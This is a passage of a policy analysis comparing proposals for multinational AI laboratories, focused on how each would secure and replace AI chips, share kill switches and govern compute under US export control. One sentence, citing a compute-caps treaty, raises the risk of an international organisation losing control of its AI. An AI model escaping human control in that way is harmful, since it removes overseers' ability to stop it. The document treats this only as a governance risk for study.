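The laboratory couldn't rely on these programmes for its hardware, because Petropoulos and colleagues choose them on the principle that one success in ten would be enough. The verification work might be useful sooner, if it helped convince the US government that the laboratory's chips weren't being diverted.

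Replacing the chips is the weakest part of the plan. The research programmes would run for five to seven years, but the €30 to €35 billion budget covers three, and the Centre's cost breakdown includes only one purchase of superchips. If chips improve by a factor of 1.6 a year, then after five years a GPU bought at the start would do about a tenth of the work of a new one. Petropoulos and colleagues expect some income from licensing technology and renting out computing capacity. But the laboratory's own researchers couldn't use the chips that were rented out, and the laboratory would have to check every computing customer for Chinese ownership.

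Serving models to customers could increase the need for chips. Petropoulos and colleagues would release the institution's early models openly, license riskier ones to selected companies, and keep the most dangerous ones in-house. The institution would then have to run those models itself for all customers, who could use them but not copy them. OpenAI used about half of its computing for serving in 2025, and even a much smaller share would take up some of the same 400,000 GPUs.

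### An Airbus with American engines

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Public AI Company" that would combine the existing efforts of countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. Each country would choose a national body to take part, such as the company Mistral in France or the public laboratory RIKEN in Japan. These bodies would share computing and jointly carry out pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from general data. Each would then adapt the model to its own language and run it in local data centres, much as national airlines operate the aircraft that Airbus builds.

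The company could start with very little hardware. Tan and colleagues think ten people could build a first product in three months with about 100,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 46 GPUs running continuously, at a cost of around $150,000. The team would begin by offering existing open models and start frontier training only after it had found customers. This is a sensible way to begin, because the US government would have little reason to block an order for 46 GPUs. But it only postpones the problem of getting enough hardware, since Tan and colleagues also want the company to compete eventually with ChatGPT and Claude.

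For the larger training runs, Tan and colleagues look to the public computing that governments are already paying for. They cite more than $18 billion in confirmed commitments across the G7 in 2024 and 2025. That is about half of what the Centre for Future Generations' 400,000 GPUs would cost at Leicht's prices, and governments have promised much of it to other users. Tan and colleagues don't name a chip supplier.

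They discuss the danger in an appendix on sovereignty, which describes "control points", parts of a digital system whose owners can set rules for everyone else. A control point becomes a "kill switch" if the system can't work without it, especially if it is a physical input such as a chip, which nobody can replace quickly. They expect companies to use kill switches rarely, except against direct competitors, because customers would stop trusting a company that did. They worry more about governments, which can order a company to end a service.

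Tan and colleagues call it "sovereignty-washing" when a global cloud company offers a service under a domestic label but keeps the real control. They don't think a supplier's good behaviour would survive serious political strain. By that standard, their own company wouldn't be sovereign either while it ran on American chips. They write that most middle powers "must find other strategies to secure global supply chains", but they don't say what these are.

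Airbus itself used American parts. Its first aircraft, the A300, entered service in 1974 with engines from General Electric. When General Electric wanted to develop another engine with the French company Snecma, the US government refused the export licence in 1972 because the engine's core came from a military design. It approved the licence the following year, after Presidents Nixon and Pompidou had discussed the matter, on condition that General Electric built the core in the United States. The engine, the CFM56, has powered thousands of Airbus and Boeing aircraft. So a multinational company can compete with American rivals while buying from American suppliers, if the governments involved are willing to settle their disputes. Airbus's task was easier in some ways than an AI laboratory's would be, because airlines keep engines for decades and Britain's Rolls-Royce also made large ones.

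Tan and colleagues come closer than the Centre to proposing a way to pay for replacements. They suggest that a national body could operate as a public utility, though they leave the choice to each country. A regulated utility charges its customers enough to recover the cost of its equipment, plus a permitted return. The equipment here would include the computing clusters, and regulators might let the utility recover the cost in two or three years. To recover the €18 billion that the Centre budgets for superchips and the links between them, the utility would have to charge customers €6 to €9 billion a year before any return.

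That would regularly bring in money for new chips, as long as enough customers paid. Tan and colleagues report that Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent of the market in France, its home country. Governments could promise to buy from the utility, but taxpayers would then cover much of the cost.

### Importing AI instead

In an essay written before *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that middle powers are very unlikely to build frontier AI and should negotiate to import it. They trail the United States and China in capital, energy, chips and talent, and in the ability to fund new models with revenue from existing ones. He writes that the most ambitious middle-power projects aim to match the computing capacity America had a year earlier.

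He also thinks a weak project can be worse than none. A government that has put a few hundred million into a national developer will be tempted to wait another year for results, and by the time it gives up, the best import deals may be gone. The government may also push its own companies to use an inferior model.

Leicht calls his alternative "compute for access". A government would make a long-term agreement with one or more American developers, based on letting them build data centres on its territory. In return, it would get negotiated access for its agencies and guaranteed terms for its businesses. OpenAI already makes deals with countries under the Stargate name, though Leicht considers most of them too limited to supply a whole economy.

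This arrangement would make chips easier to get, because the American developer would order them and both it and Nvidia would want the US government to allow the shipment. But the host country would not control the machines on its territory, and they would run someone else's model.

An importer would still face risks. In case prices rise, Leicht suggests contracts and software that let it change supplier. A supplier might also divert scarce computing to its own training runs or to customers at home, and a country can't stockpile AI as it can oil, so he recommends spreading contracts over several developers and locations. For a complete cut-off, the hardest risk to guard against, he suggests secure data centres for national-security work and a weaker developer in a close ally, perhaps Mistral, as a fallback.

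### The full price of building

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht asks what a serious attempt would involve if importing became too risky. He estimates the total cost at about $500 billion over four years, with more than half going to chips and data centres. Another $80 billion would pay for what he calls bribes, such as lower electricity prices for industry and payments to the regions that host data centres.

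The project would be a company funded and owned mostly by governments. It would put data centres in places with available electricity, such as Australia, Scandinavia and Spain for renewable power, and France and Finland for nuclear. Until the data centres opened, it would spend about $25 billion on rentals and on taking over the members' public supercomputers.

Leicht treats construction as difficult but familiar work, and points out that Germany built gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. He thinks buying the chips without American interference would be harder, so he proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped the sale of chips, members would withhold things that American AI companies need, such as EUV machines, raw materials and possibly memory. The threat would also be aimed at Nvidia, giving it a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue. Leicht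 thinks this could work because members would be asking only for permission to keep buying. He also calls it "a highly risky bet", because members could no longer use that leverage to seek access to American models.

The coalition's likely membership weakens the shield. Leicht expects the coalition to begin with the EU, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Japan, South Korea or the United Kingdom would reliably join. Without South Korea, the members couldn't threaten to withhold memory chips, which would have the fastest effect, and would have to rely mainly on threatening to withhold EUV machines.

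The shield also works best while Americans don't take the project seriously, as Leicht himself says, because they would rather tolerate a European effort they expect to fail than endanger their own supply chain. But it is hard to spend $500 billion without attracting attention, and the founders would have to persuade parliaments and top researchers that the project would succeed. Leicht expects Washington to reconsider once the project succeeds. If the 3 million chips arrived evenly over four years, a ban after two years would leave the laboratory with half of them, just when he hopes it might deploy its first frontier model.

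The project would need American AI agents as well as American chips. Leicht expects agents to do much of the work in any frontier laboratory, and the project would have none of its own at first. He budgets $3 billion to rent foreign agents over 18 months, and relying on them would give American developers and their government another way to slow the project down.

Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen. He says readers can take the essay as a plan or as proof that the plan is unrealistic, and he predicts that governments will go back to managing their dependence through import deals.

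### Would a smaller effort be enough?

Abecassis and colleagues, whose memo came out months before *The Moonshot*, argue that a partnership could succeed without matching American spending. One reason they give is that further progress, for example in reasoning, may depend on new algorithms. They would fund many small exploratory projects and a few large ones. Leicht thinks such work belongs in a broad portfolio, and names LawZero, founded by the memo's co-author Yoshua Bengio, as a prominent example. But he calls it a long shot, and expects that a developer with more chips would probably find any better method first.

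Leicht is probably right about the odds, but a successful bet would help with supply as well as cost. If a new method cut his figure of 3 million chips to 300,000, the laboratory would need less than half of what the EU's seven gigafactories would hold. It might get an order of that size delivered before the US government changed its mind about allowing the sale. The laboratory would still depend on the United States for those chips and their replacements.

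Abecassis and colleagues also propose that the partnership concentrate on general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and understanding images as well as text, and leave applications to others. This aim is only somewhat narrower, because developers need their largest training runs for these abilities. The partnership would therefore save chips mainly on serving customers, and Leicht's estimate already allows for that saving.

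Abecassis and colleagues also see value in a partnership that falls short of the frontier, and Leicht partly agrees. He dismisses a second-best model as an answer to a hostile United States, but in his essay on imports he wants allies to keep a second-best developer in case they lose access. His two positions are compatible if the fallback is cheap, and he would give it only limited support. A fallback also needs little new hardware, because it can run on machines the members already own. An American refusal would therefore harm it much less than it would harm a frontier project.

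Abecassis and colleagues add that the infrastructure would be useful even if AI progress stalled, and the Centre for Future Generations suggests renting out the GPUs if the research failed. These are good answers to a minister who fears wasting money on the wrong research, but they don't address the risk that the chips never arrive.

### What governments have offered so far

The closest official project to these plans is the seven-state European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Its members are considering 100 million GPU-hours a year. That is a thousand times what Tan and colleagues want for their first product, but only about 3 percent of what the GPUs in the Centre's plan would provide in a year.

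The offer could also lose value over time. If the states provide the same machines for all five years, and new chips keep improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, an hour on those machines in the fifth year will be worth about 15 percent of an hour on a new chip. EFAI would do better to ask for a specified amount of calculation that rises each year, and let the states decide which machines to use. The states would then have to replace their hardware to keep the promise.

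Having AMD as a founding partner might give EFAI an alternative if Nvidia's chips were late. It wouldn't protect EFAI from the US government, which can stop AMD's exports as easily as Nvidia's.

The gigafactories would provide far more hardware, though the EU didn't design them for a single laboratory. If EuroHPC and the member states let EFAI use a tenth of the 700,000 GPUs, it would have about six times as much as its members are now considering. In June 2026, before the call for bids opened, Leicht complained that the European Commission had weakened both the gigafactories and its frontier AI initiative until they were no longer ambitious.

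### The plans compared

| | Abecassis and colleagues | Centre for Future Generations | Tan and colleagues | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of chips | American GPUs, assuming continued access | Nvidia superchips or equivalents | Public computing, no chip supplier named | American GPUs, about 3 million |
| Ownership | Members, after some renting at first | The laboratory | National bodies that share their computing | A company owned mostly by governments |
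| Location | A few core facilities and members' own sites | One to five campuses | Shared pre-training, with models running in national data centres | Several countries with available electricity |
| If the US refuses | Invest in members' own chip industry | Other makers' chips, and research on new hardware | Names the danger but gives no plan | Withhold EUV machines, materials and perhaps memory |
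| Replacements | Rising investment by members | One purchase budgeted, then some income from licences and rentals | Optional utility charges over two or three years | Four years of purchases, then subsidies and revenue |

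## How do plans that include the United States or China handle hardware?

If the United States joins a laboratory, it will want the laboratory to get its chips. The other members will still depend on the United States, because it can outvote them and most of the computers may be on its territory. The most detailed plan of this kind is "Intelsat for AGI", by the philosopher Will MacAskill for Forethought.

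### The hardware terms of Intelsat for AGI

The project Forethought proposes would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their place in the chip supply chain. The founders would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development work, and no member could train frontier models outside the project.

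The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and pay in proportion. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't train frontier models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries would vote.

Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Members could contribute in kind, so South Korea might provide part of its share as memory. Members would also get the right to buy frontier chips, defined as H100s or better.

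The right to buy chips would give Germany or Japan little in late 2026, because Nvidia can already ship to both without a licence. The right is valuable because other countries could have worse access. The draft treaty doesn't list chips among the benefits for non-members, and countries in bad standing would lose all AI-related trade. The right doesn't specify quantities or delivery dates, so it wouldn't move a member up Nvidia's queue. Forethought suggests that suppliers might sell sufficiently advanced chips only to the project, which would conflict with members' right to buy their own.

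Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP, the size of the example run used earlier. A member could own 290,000 H100s and serve models on them all year, but it would need approval to use them for a single training run of more than a hundred days.

The project would need many chips for its larger training runs. If the largest run without the project would use the 550,000 GPUs planned for xAI's Colossus 2, a run three times larger would need 1.65 million GPUs and one ten times larger would need 5.5 million, unless they took longer. Those quantities equal 6 and 21 percent of the high-end accelerators that DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to ship in 2027. Forethought thinks governments could help by promising in advance to buy very large numbers of chips, commissioning power plants, and waiving environmental restrictions.

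It also predicts that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without the project, and says that governments might find it hard to invest that much. The eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion to match that run and $450 billion to triple it.

### Who would decide on chip purchases?

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would have by itself, and major decisions would need two-thirds. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes choosing the developer, deploying a model and excluding a would-be member, but not buying chips. The United States could therefore probably choose the supplier, the size of each order and which site got the first delivery.

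The equal division of compute would give the allies some protection, depending on how the members measured compute. If the American sites had a million GB200-type GPUs and the allied sites had a million H100s, the allies would have half of the chips but only 29 percent of the computing power.

The original Intelsat protected its smaller members better. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes but needed another 12.5 percent from other members for 14 kinds of important decision. These included budgets, contracts and launches, which were the closest things Intelsat had to chip purchases. If members couldn't agree on those within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, so the United States still needed some allied support. Allies negotiating an AGI treaty could ask for the same rule on large chip orders and delivery schedules.

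The two-thirds rule also constrains the United States less than the American share of the equity suggests, because companies don't vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, and the 10 percent for countries in good standing carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of the 67 remaining votes, or 78 percent, and could pass major decisions alone. If countries bought the 23 percent instead, it would have 58 percent and need some allies.

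In the main text, Forethought also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. With nine founders, that means six, so the four chip-supply countries could block a decision together. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement. The allies should insist on restoring it, because without it their place in the supply chain might not give them a veto.

### Taiwan as an ordinary investor

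Forethought leaves Taiwan, which makes most leading accelerators, off the list of founders so that China is more likely to join. Taiwan could still buy equity under the name "Chinese Taipei", and MacAskill suggests in a footnote that it might get a discount for providing chip factories.

The supply plan has a large gap. One of the benefits it offers Washington is that TSMC would expand and serve the project's suppliers first, but the founders can't promise what a Taiwanese company will do. Taiwan's government would also have to approve exports to a project whose membership the founders had arranged partly to please Beijing. Taiwan would have few votes in the project, no kill switch and no guaranteed share of the data centres.

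Taiwan relies on American arms, so the United States could probably get its cooperation anyway. The other founders couldn't count on the same cooperation and might need the United States to speak to Taiwan for them.

Taiwan could be brought closer to the project without a founding seat. The draft treaty lets companies worth more than $1 trillion buy equity, and TSMC is large enough. As a shareholder, it would profit if the project succeeded. Nuclear inspections offer another model, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). (David Abecassis, the coauthor, is not the lead author of the middle-power memo.) Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement that includes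 the United States. A similar agreement with the laboratory could set quantities and delivery dates for wafers and packaging.

### A kill switch in another country's data centre

Forethought wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. If the United States seized the data centres after the project had built AGI, another founder could shut them down.

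The switch would have to work while the American government controlled the building. The chips would have to stop by themselves unless they regularly received permission to continue, because American engineers could block a stop signal from abroad by disconnecting the cable. Congressman Bill Foster plans to propose a licensing scheme that works this way. Even with such a scheme, the US government could order Nvidia to write firmware that ignored the switch, so the other founders would need their own lock on the hardware, one that Nvidia couldn't remove.

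Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing strong controls on chips would take two to five years. The estimate assumes that a capable state might tamper with the chips in secret but would fear getting caught. A state that had openly seized a data centre would no longer need to avoid detection, so it could take the machines apart.

Shared switches would also make accidents more likely. Suppose each of the nine founders had a 2 percent chance per year of shutting the project down because of a mistake, a hack or a domestic political crisis. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one shutdown would be 17 percent a year. Requiring any two founders to act together would reduce that to about 1 percent, but a founder that noticed a seizure would have to convince another before responding.

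MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept shared switches, so he suggests instead that each founder own some of the GPUs and be able to destroy them. That ability would be much easier to enforce for machines on a founder's own territory. If the allies held half of the GPUs and destroyed them, the United States would lose half of the project's computing power. Since leading clusters grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, that would set it back about nine months. A government that already had AGI might well accept such a delay, especially since it could also use American companies' private data centres.

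The American half of the compute would probably matter more than the allied half. Training across long distances leaves chips idle, so the project would have good reason to do its largest runs on the American campuses. If the other eight founders divided their half equally, each would host about 6 percent of the compute. That share would be useful for experiments and for serving models, but AGI would most likely be trained in the United States.

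For this reason, Forethought also wants to encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use a stored copy unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. But a data centre needs usable weights to run the model. If the United States seized a running data centre, it might get the weights without the other founders' consent.

### Why would Washington join?

Forethought's plan includes both inducements and threats for the United States. The inducements include sharing the cost, attracting foreign researchers, and reassuring American researchers who wouldn't want to work on a purely national project. The United States would also get a more secure supply chain, with priority for its chip orders, better cyber-defences at suppliers, and promises not to supply countries in bad standing.

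Cost-sharing looks like a weak incentive for the United States. If the project cost $500 billion, as in Leicht's estimate for a middle-power laboratory, the eight other founders would pay $75 billion. Nvidia sold that much data-centre hardware about every nine weeks in late 2026. Priority access to chips isn't worth much to Washington either, because American companies already get them first.

Secure supply and denying chips to rivals matter more to Washington, but it already pursues both through Pax Silica without giving its partners votes or kill switches. The National (2026) also describes Trump as trusting the private sector more than his predecessor did. His administration would need a strong reason to put American AI companies' most valuable work under an international organisation.

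Besides withholding lithography machines, the allies could threaten to supply China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI. They could also start a rival project, or buy as many chips as possible and use them only in an international project. Forethought even mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war.

Several of these threats would be hard to carry out. One is withholding GPUs, which the eight other founders don't make in large numbers. To stockpile chips, they would have to buy them from American companies, and the US government could block the sales. It's also very hard to imagine Canada or the Netherlands bombing a data centre in Texas.

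Forethought replies that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power. It adds that the threats needn't be very credible, since the United States would keep control of most decisions. The history of Intelsat gives this some support, since MacAskill and Hadshar found that the United States chose a multilateral satellite system without substantial pressure from its allies. But the United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to build ground stations or let American companies build them. An American AI company doesn't need foreign facilities in the same way, because it can serve foreign customers from Texas.

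If American leaders expected AI to speed up its own development dramatically, they would be willing to pay more for a joint project, but they might be less willing to give eight other governments a way to switch it off. Forethought thinks this belief would make such a project more likely, but doesn't expect American leaders to hold it. MacAskill has become more hesitant about whether the project is a good idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to produce safe AI.

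The allies would do best to negotiate soon. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States could stop depending on TSMC and ASML once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. It already has about 11 million H100 equivalents, so it might not be far from that point.

Waiting for better terms could also go badly for American allies. Members of the original Intelsat negotiated a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent. Forethought's plan copies this renegotiation by requiring new arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. But the allies of the 1960s expected the American technological lead to shrink, whereas after AGI the United States might need its allies less than ever.

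### A laboratory with no legal competitors

Intelsat for AGI would restrict frontier training outside the project. Some plans go much further by giving one institution exclusive or supervised control of all large-scale training. Such a laboratory wouldn't have to outbid Amazon for chips, because it would have the only legal use for the largest clusters. But it would need governments to find everyone else's chips and make sure nobody used them for large-scale training.

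An early plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposed that MAGIC be the world's only advanced AI facility. Other developers could not carry out training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Member states would order cloud companies to block such runs, which the companies could do fairly easily because they already track their customers' usage. To reach developers with their own machines, governments would keep a directory of chips and restrict exports of accelerators, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries outside the agreement.

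*Taking control* (2023) adds a middle tier. Training above a "moratorium threshold" would be legal only inside MAGIC. Between that and a lower "danger threshold", other developers could train under the supervision of MAGIC or a regulator it had certified.

Enforcement has become harder since 2023. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than a hundred actors could gather enough compute for the most advanced models. But about 290 H100s can complete 10^24 operations in a hundred days, and many universities and medium-sized companies could afford the roughly $9 million they cost at 2025 prices. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold as algorithms improved, which would mean monitoring still more machines.

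They don't explain where MAGIC would get its own hardware, but a ban on competitors would free a lot of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's frontier laboratory were together using about 5.5 million H100 equivalents. If all four used half of their chips for research and training, as OpenAI did, a ban would free up to 2.75 million. The companies would want to use these to serve customers, so MAGIC would have to rent or buy them. Scher and colleagues note that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays fair compensation. A monopoly laboratory with American support could therefore have a large cluster within months, without waiting for TSMC to make new chips.

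The project's location could still disrupt its supply of chips. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral country such as Singapore, where new shipments of advanced chips now need an American licence. The US government would presumably grant a licence to a project it belonged to, but it could refuse later ones.

*International Treaty for Global Compute Caps* objects to giving such a laboratory any exemption. If nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international organisation could lose control of its AI just as a company could. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC start with models no more capable than existing ones, and stop if it couldn't prove them safe. That reduces the danger, provided the member governments are willing to leave an extremely expensive cluster idle.

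*A Narrow Path*, a later plan to prevent human extinction from AI, proposes that countries first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then set up international institutions to keep the ban in place, and then develop the science for powerful AI under human control. Chips bought today would be useless by the time that development began, so the members would have to keep control over chip production for decades instead of buying one large cluster.

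One commenter on *A Narrow Path* worried that a computing company might be slow to use a kill switch on its own machines because of the cost, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator. But the regulator may not be independent either. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* argues from Chinese experience in technology, finance and energy that national enforcement can fail for domestic political reasons. A chip register also depends on governments to fill it in accurately.

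### Tracking every large cluster

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Their draft agreement would stop frontier development rather than set up a laboratory. It contains the most detailed rules for controlling hardware, and a monopoly laboratory would need such rules too.

| Hardware | What the MIRI draft requires |
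|---|---|
| Clusters above 16 H100 equivalents | Governments register them within 120 days and update the register every 90 days |
| Transfers | Governments give 14 days' notice and wait for approval |
| Broken chips | They count as working until inspectors certify their destruction |
| New chips | Monitors follow them from the foundry and memory factory to the data centre |
| Sales to member countries | Approval is normal for chips, but the US and China must both agree to sales of AI chipmaking machines |
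| Sales to other countries | Denial is normal |
| Total production | The US and China may limit it |

The concentrated supply chain makes monitoring new chips feasible. According to Scher and colleagues, probably only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used for most AI chips. Inspectors could therefore count nearly every accelerator as it left the factory, though the same concentration also lets a supplier refuse to supply a laboratory.

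Finding existing chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find clusters of 10,000 chips without much trouble, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters below 100 could be quite difficult to find. But 16 H100s would take about two years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, so missing a few small clusters wouldn't matter much at first.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. To catch the same models, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. By the third year, a single H100 would be over the limit. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable, though such research is much harder to monitor than chips.

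MIRI argues that the agreement could work even if some countries stayed out, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, factories and cloud access could detect and deter AI efforts outside it. That depends heavily on China's membership. A coalition without China couldn't send inspectors to Huawei or SMIC, and anyone it refused to supply would have an obvious alternative in Chinese chips. If China joined, nearly all producers of advanced AI chips would be under the same rules.

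The draft prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute of the example run. But its technical body could authorise exceptions, and Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored development project might be one condition for ending the halt. That project could develop into a laboratory if both the United States and China agreed to it.

Production limits might prevent such a laboratory from expanding quickly, but no competitor could expand either, so ageing hardware wouldn't put it behind. The main risk to its supply would be refusal by one of the two governments. The draft would also let the two governments disable chips remotely, but only by consensus, so each could veto a shutdown of its own machines. Other members would have no veto. Forethought's plan, by contrast, would in principle let New Zealand shut down a data centre in Texas.

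*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, whose decision-making would at first be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community. That precedent fits the supply problem well because the Community's 1951 treaty let a common authority allocate coal and steel among the six member countries in a serious shortage. A laboratory could adopt a similar rule for accelerators, fixing each member's share before a shortage began, but it would need the consent of the chip companies' home governments.

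### Shares instead of machines

In "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI" (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies, rather than a new intergovernmental laboratory, develop AGI. The companies would operate under stronger corporate governance and government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them.

Hardware would be much easier to obtain if the laboratory were an existing American company that sold shares to foreign investors, such as Japanese and Brazilian ones. The company would keep its chip contracts and data centres, and wouldn't need an export licence for machines in the United States. Chinese investors could own a minority without becoming the company's ultimate parent, though American investment rules might still keep them out.

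The investors would get profits and perhaps some influence, but no machines, much as Iran owned part of Eurodif but got no uranium. That may be acceptable to a government that mainly wants a share of the wealth from AGI, but it wouldn't help one that fears losing access to AI in a dispute with Washington.

### China's organisation and the talks with Washington

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. He listed the short supply of AI chips among the obstacles to progress. China's action plan, released at the same time, called for more data centres and computing capacity, with particular support for developing countries. The AI organisation that China founded in July 2026 seems to have resulted from this proposal.

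A headquarters in Shanghai would be a serious handicap for a laboratory that wanted to train models, because the November 2026 rule's limit on Chinese use of foreign data centres would probably apply to it, even if most of its members were in Africa or Latin America. China could supply some of Huawei's scarce Ascend chips instead, but sharing openly released models and some capacity to run them would be far easier.

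The United States and China have also begun talks on AI. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. Neither commits the two governments to developing models together or licensing chips. Less than two months later, the US Commerce Department issued the November rule, and Beijing objected.

An incident channel could still help a joint laboratory later, because the two sides would need a way to discuss a suspicious shutdown or a missing shipment. But Goldstein and Salib's OpenSeek would require an agreement to share computing equally, which is a far bigger step than agreeing to report accidents.

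### Concentrated power and shared secrets

A body that controlled the world's large clusters could use a chip register to enforce safety rules, but also to cut off a country over an unrelated dispute. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and it also licenses most accelerators, so an ally that fell out with Washington could lose both influence over the project and access to chips.

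Forethought takes this danger seriously but argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single country, because each member would demand protection from the others. Scher and colleagues compare an agreement with having none, in which case they think perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. Both replies are partly convincing, but the first depends on whether the smaller members' protections would work. An ally with a reliable blocking vote on chip deliveries would be better protected than one with a kill switch that American engineers could bypass.

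Wider membership also makes secrets harder to keep. MacAskill and Hadshar say that a project limited to the Five Eyes would have fewer problems with trust, but that group is a poor one for hardware because it includes none of the four chip-supply founders. Intelsat struggled to get technical information from military satellite programmes because of American arms-export rules, even though the United States was its largest member.

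Hausenloy and colleagues suggest letting many countries join the ban while only a few take part in the most sensitive research. The other countries would still get a share of the benefits. Restricting the research would limit the number of people who could steal a model, but a government might hesitate to supply memory or machines for work it couldn't see.

Inspection creates a similar difficulty, because MAGIC would isolate its machines from the internet, while a monitoring system needs evidence of what those machines are doing. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access, and would bar inspectors from taking data out of training facilities. A laboratory could accept those terms at one or two large campuses. They would be harder to apply at sites in nine founding countries, each with its own security service, and a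 thief would need to get into only one site.
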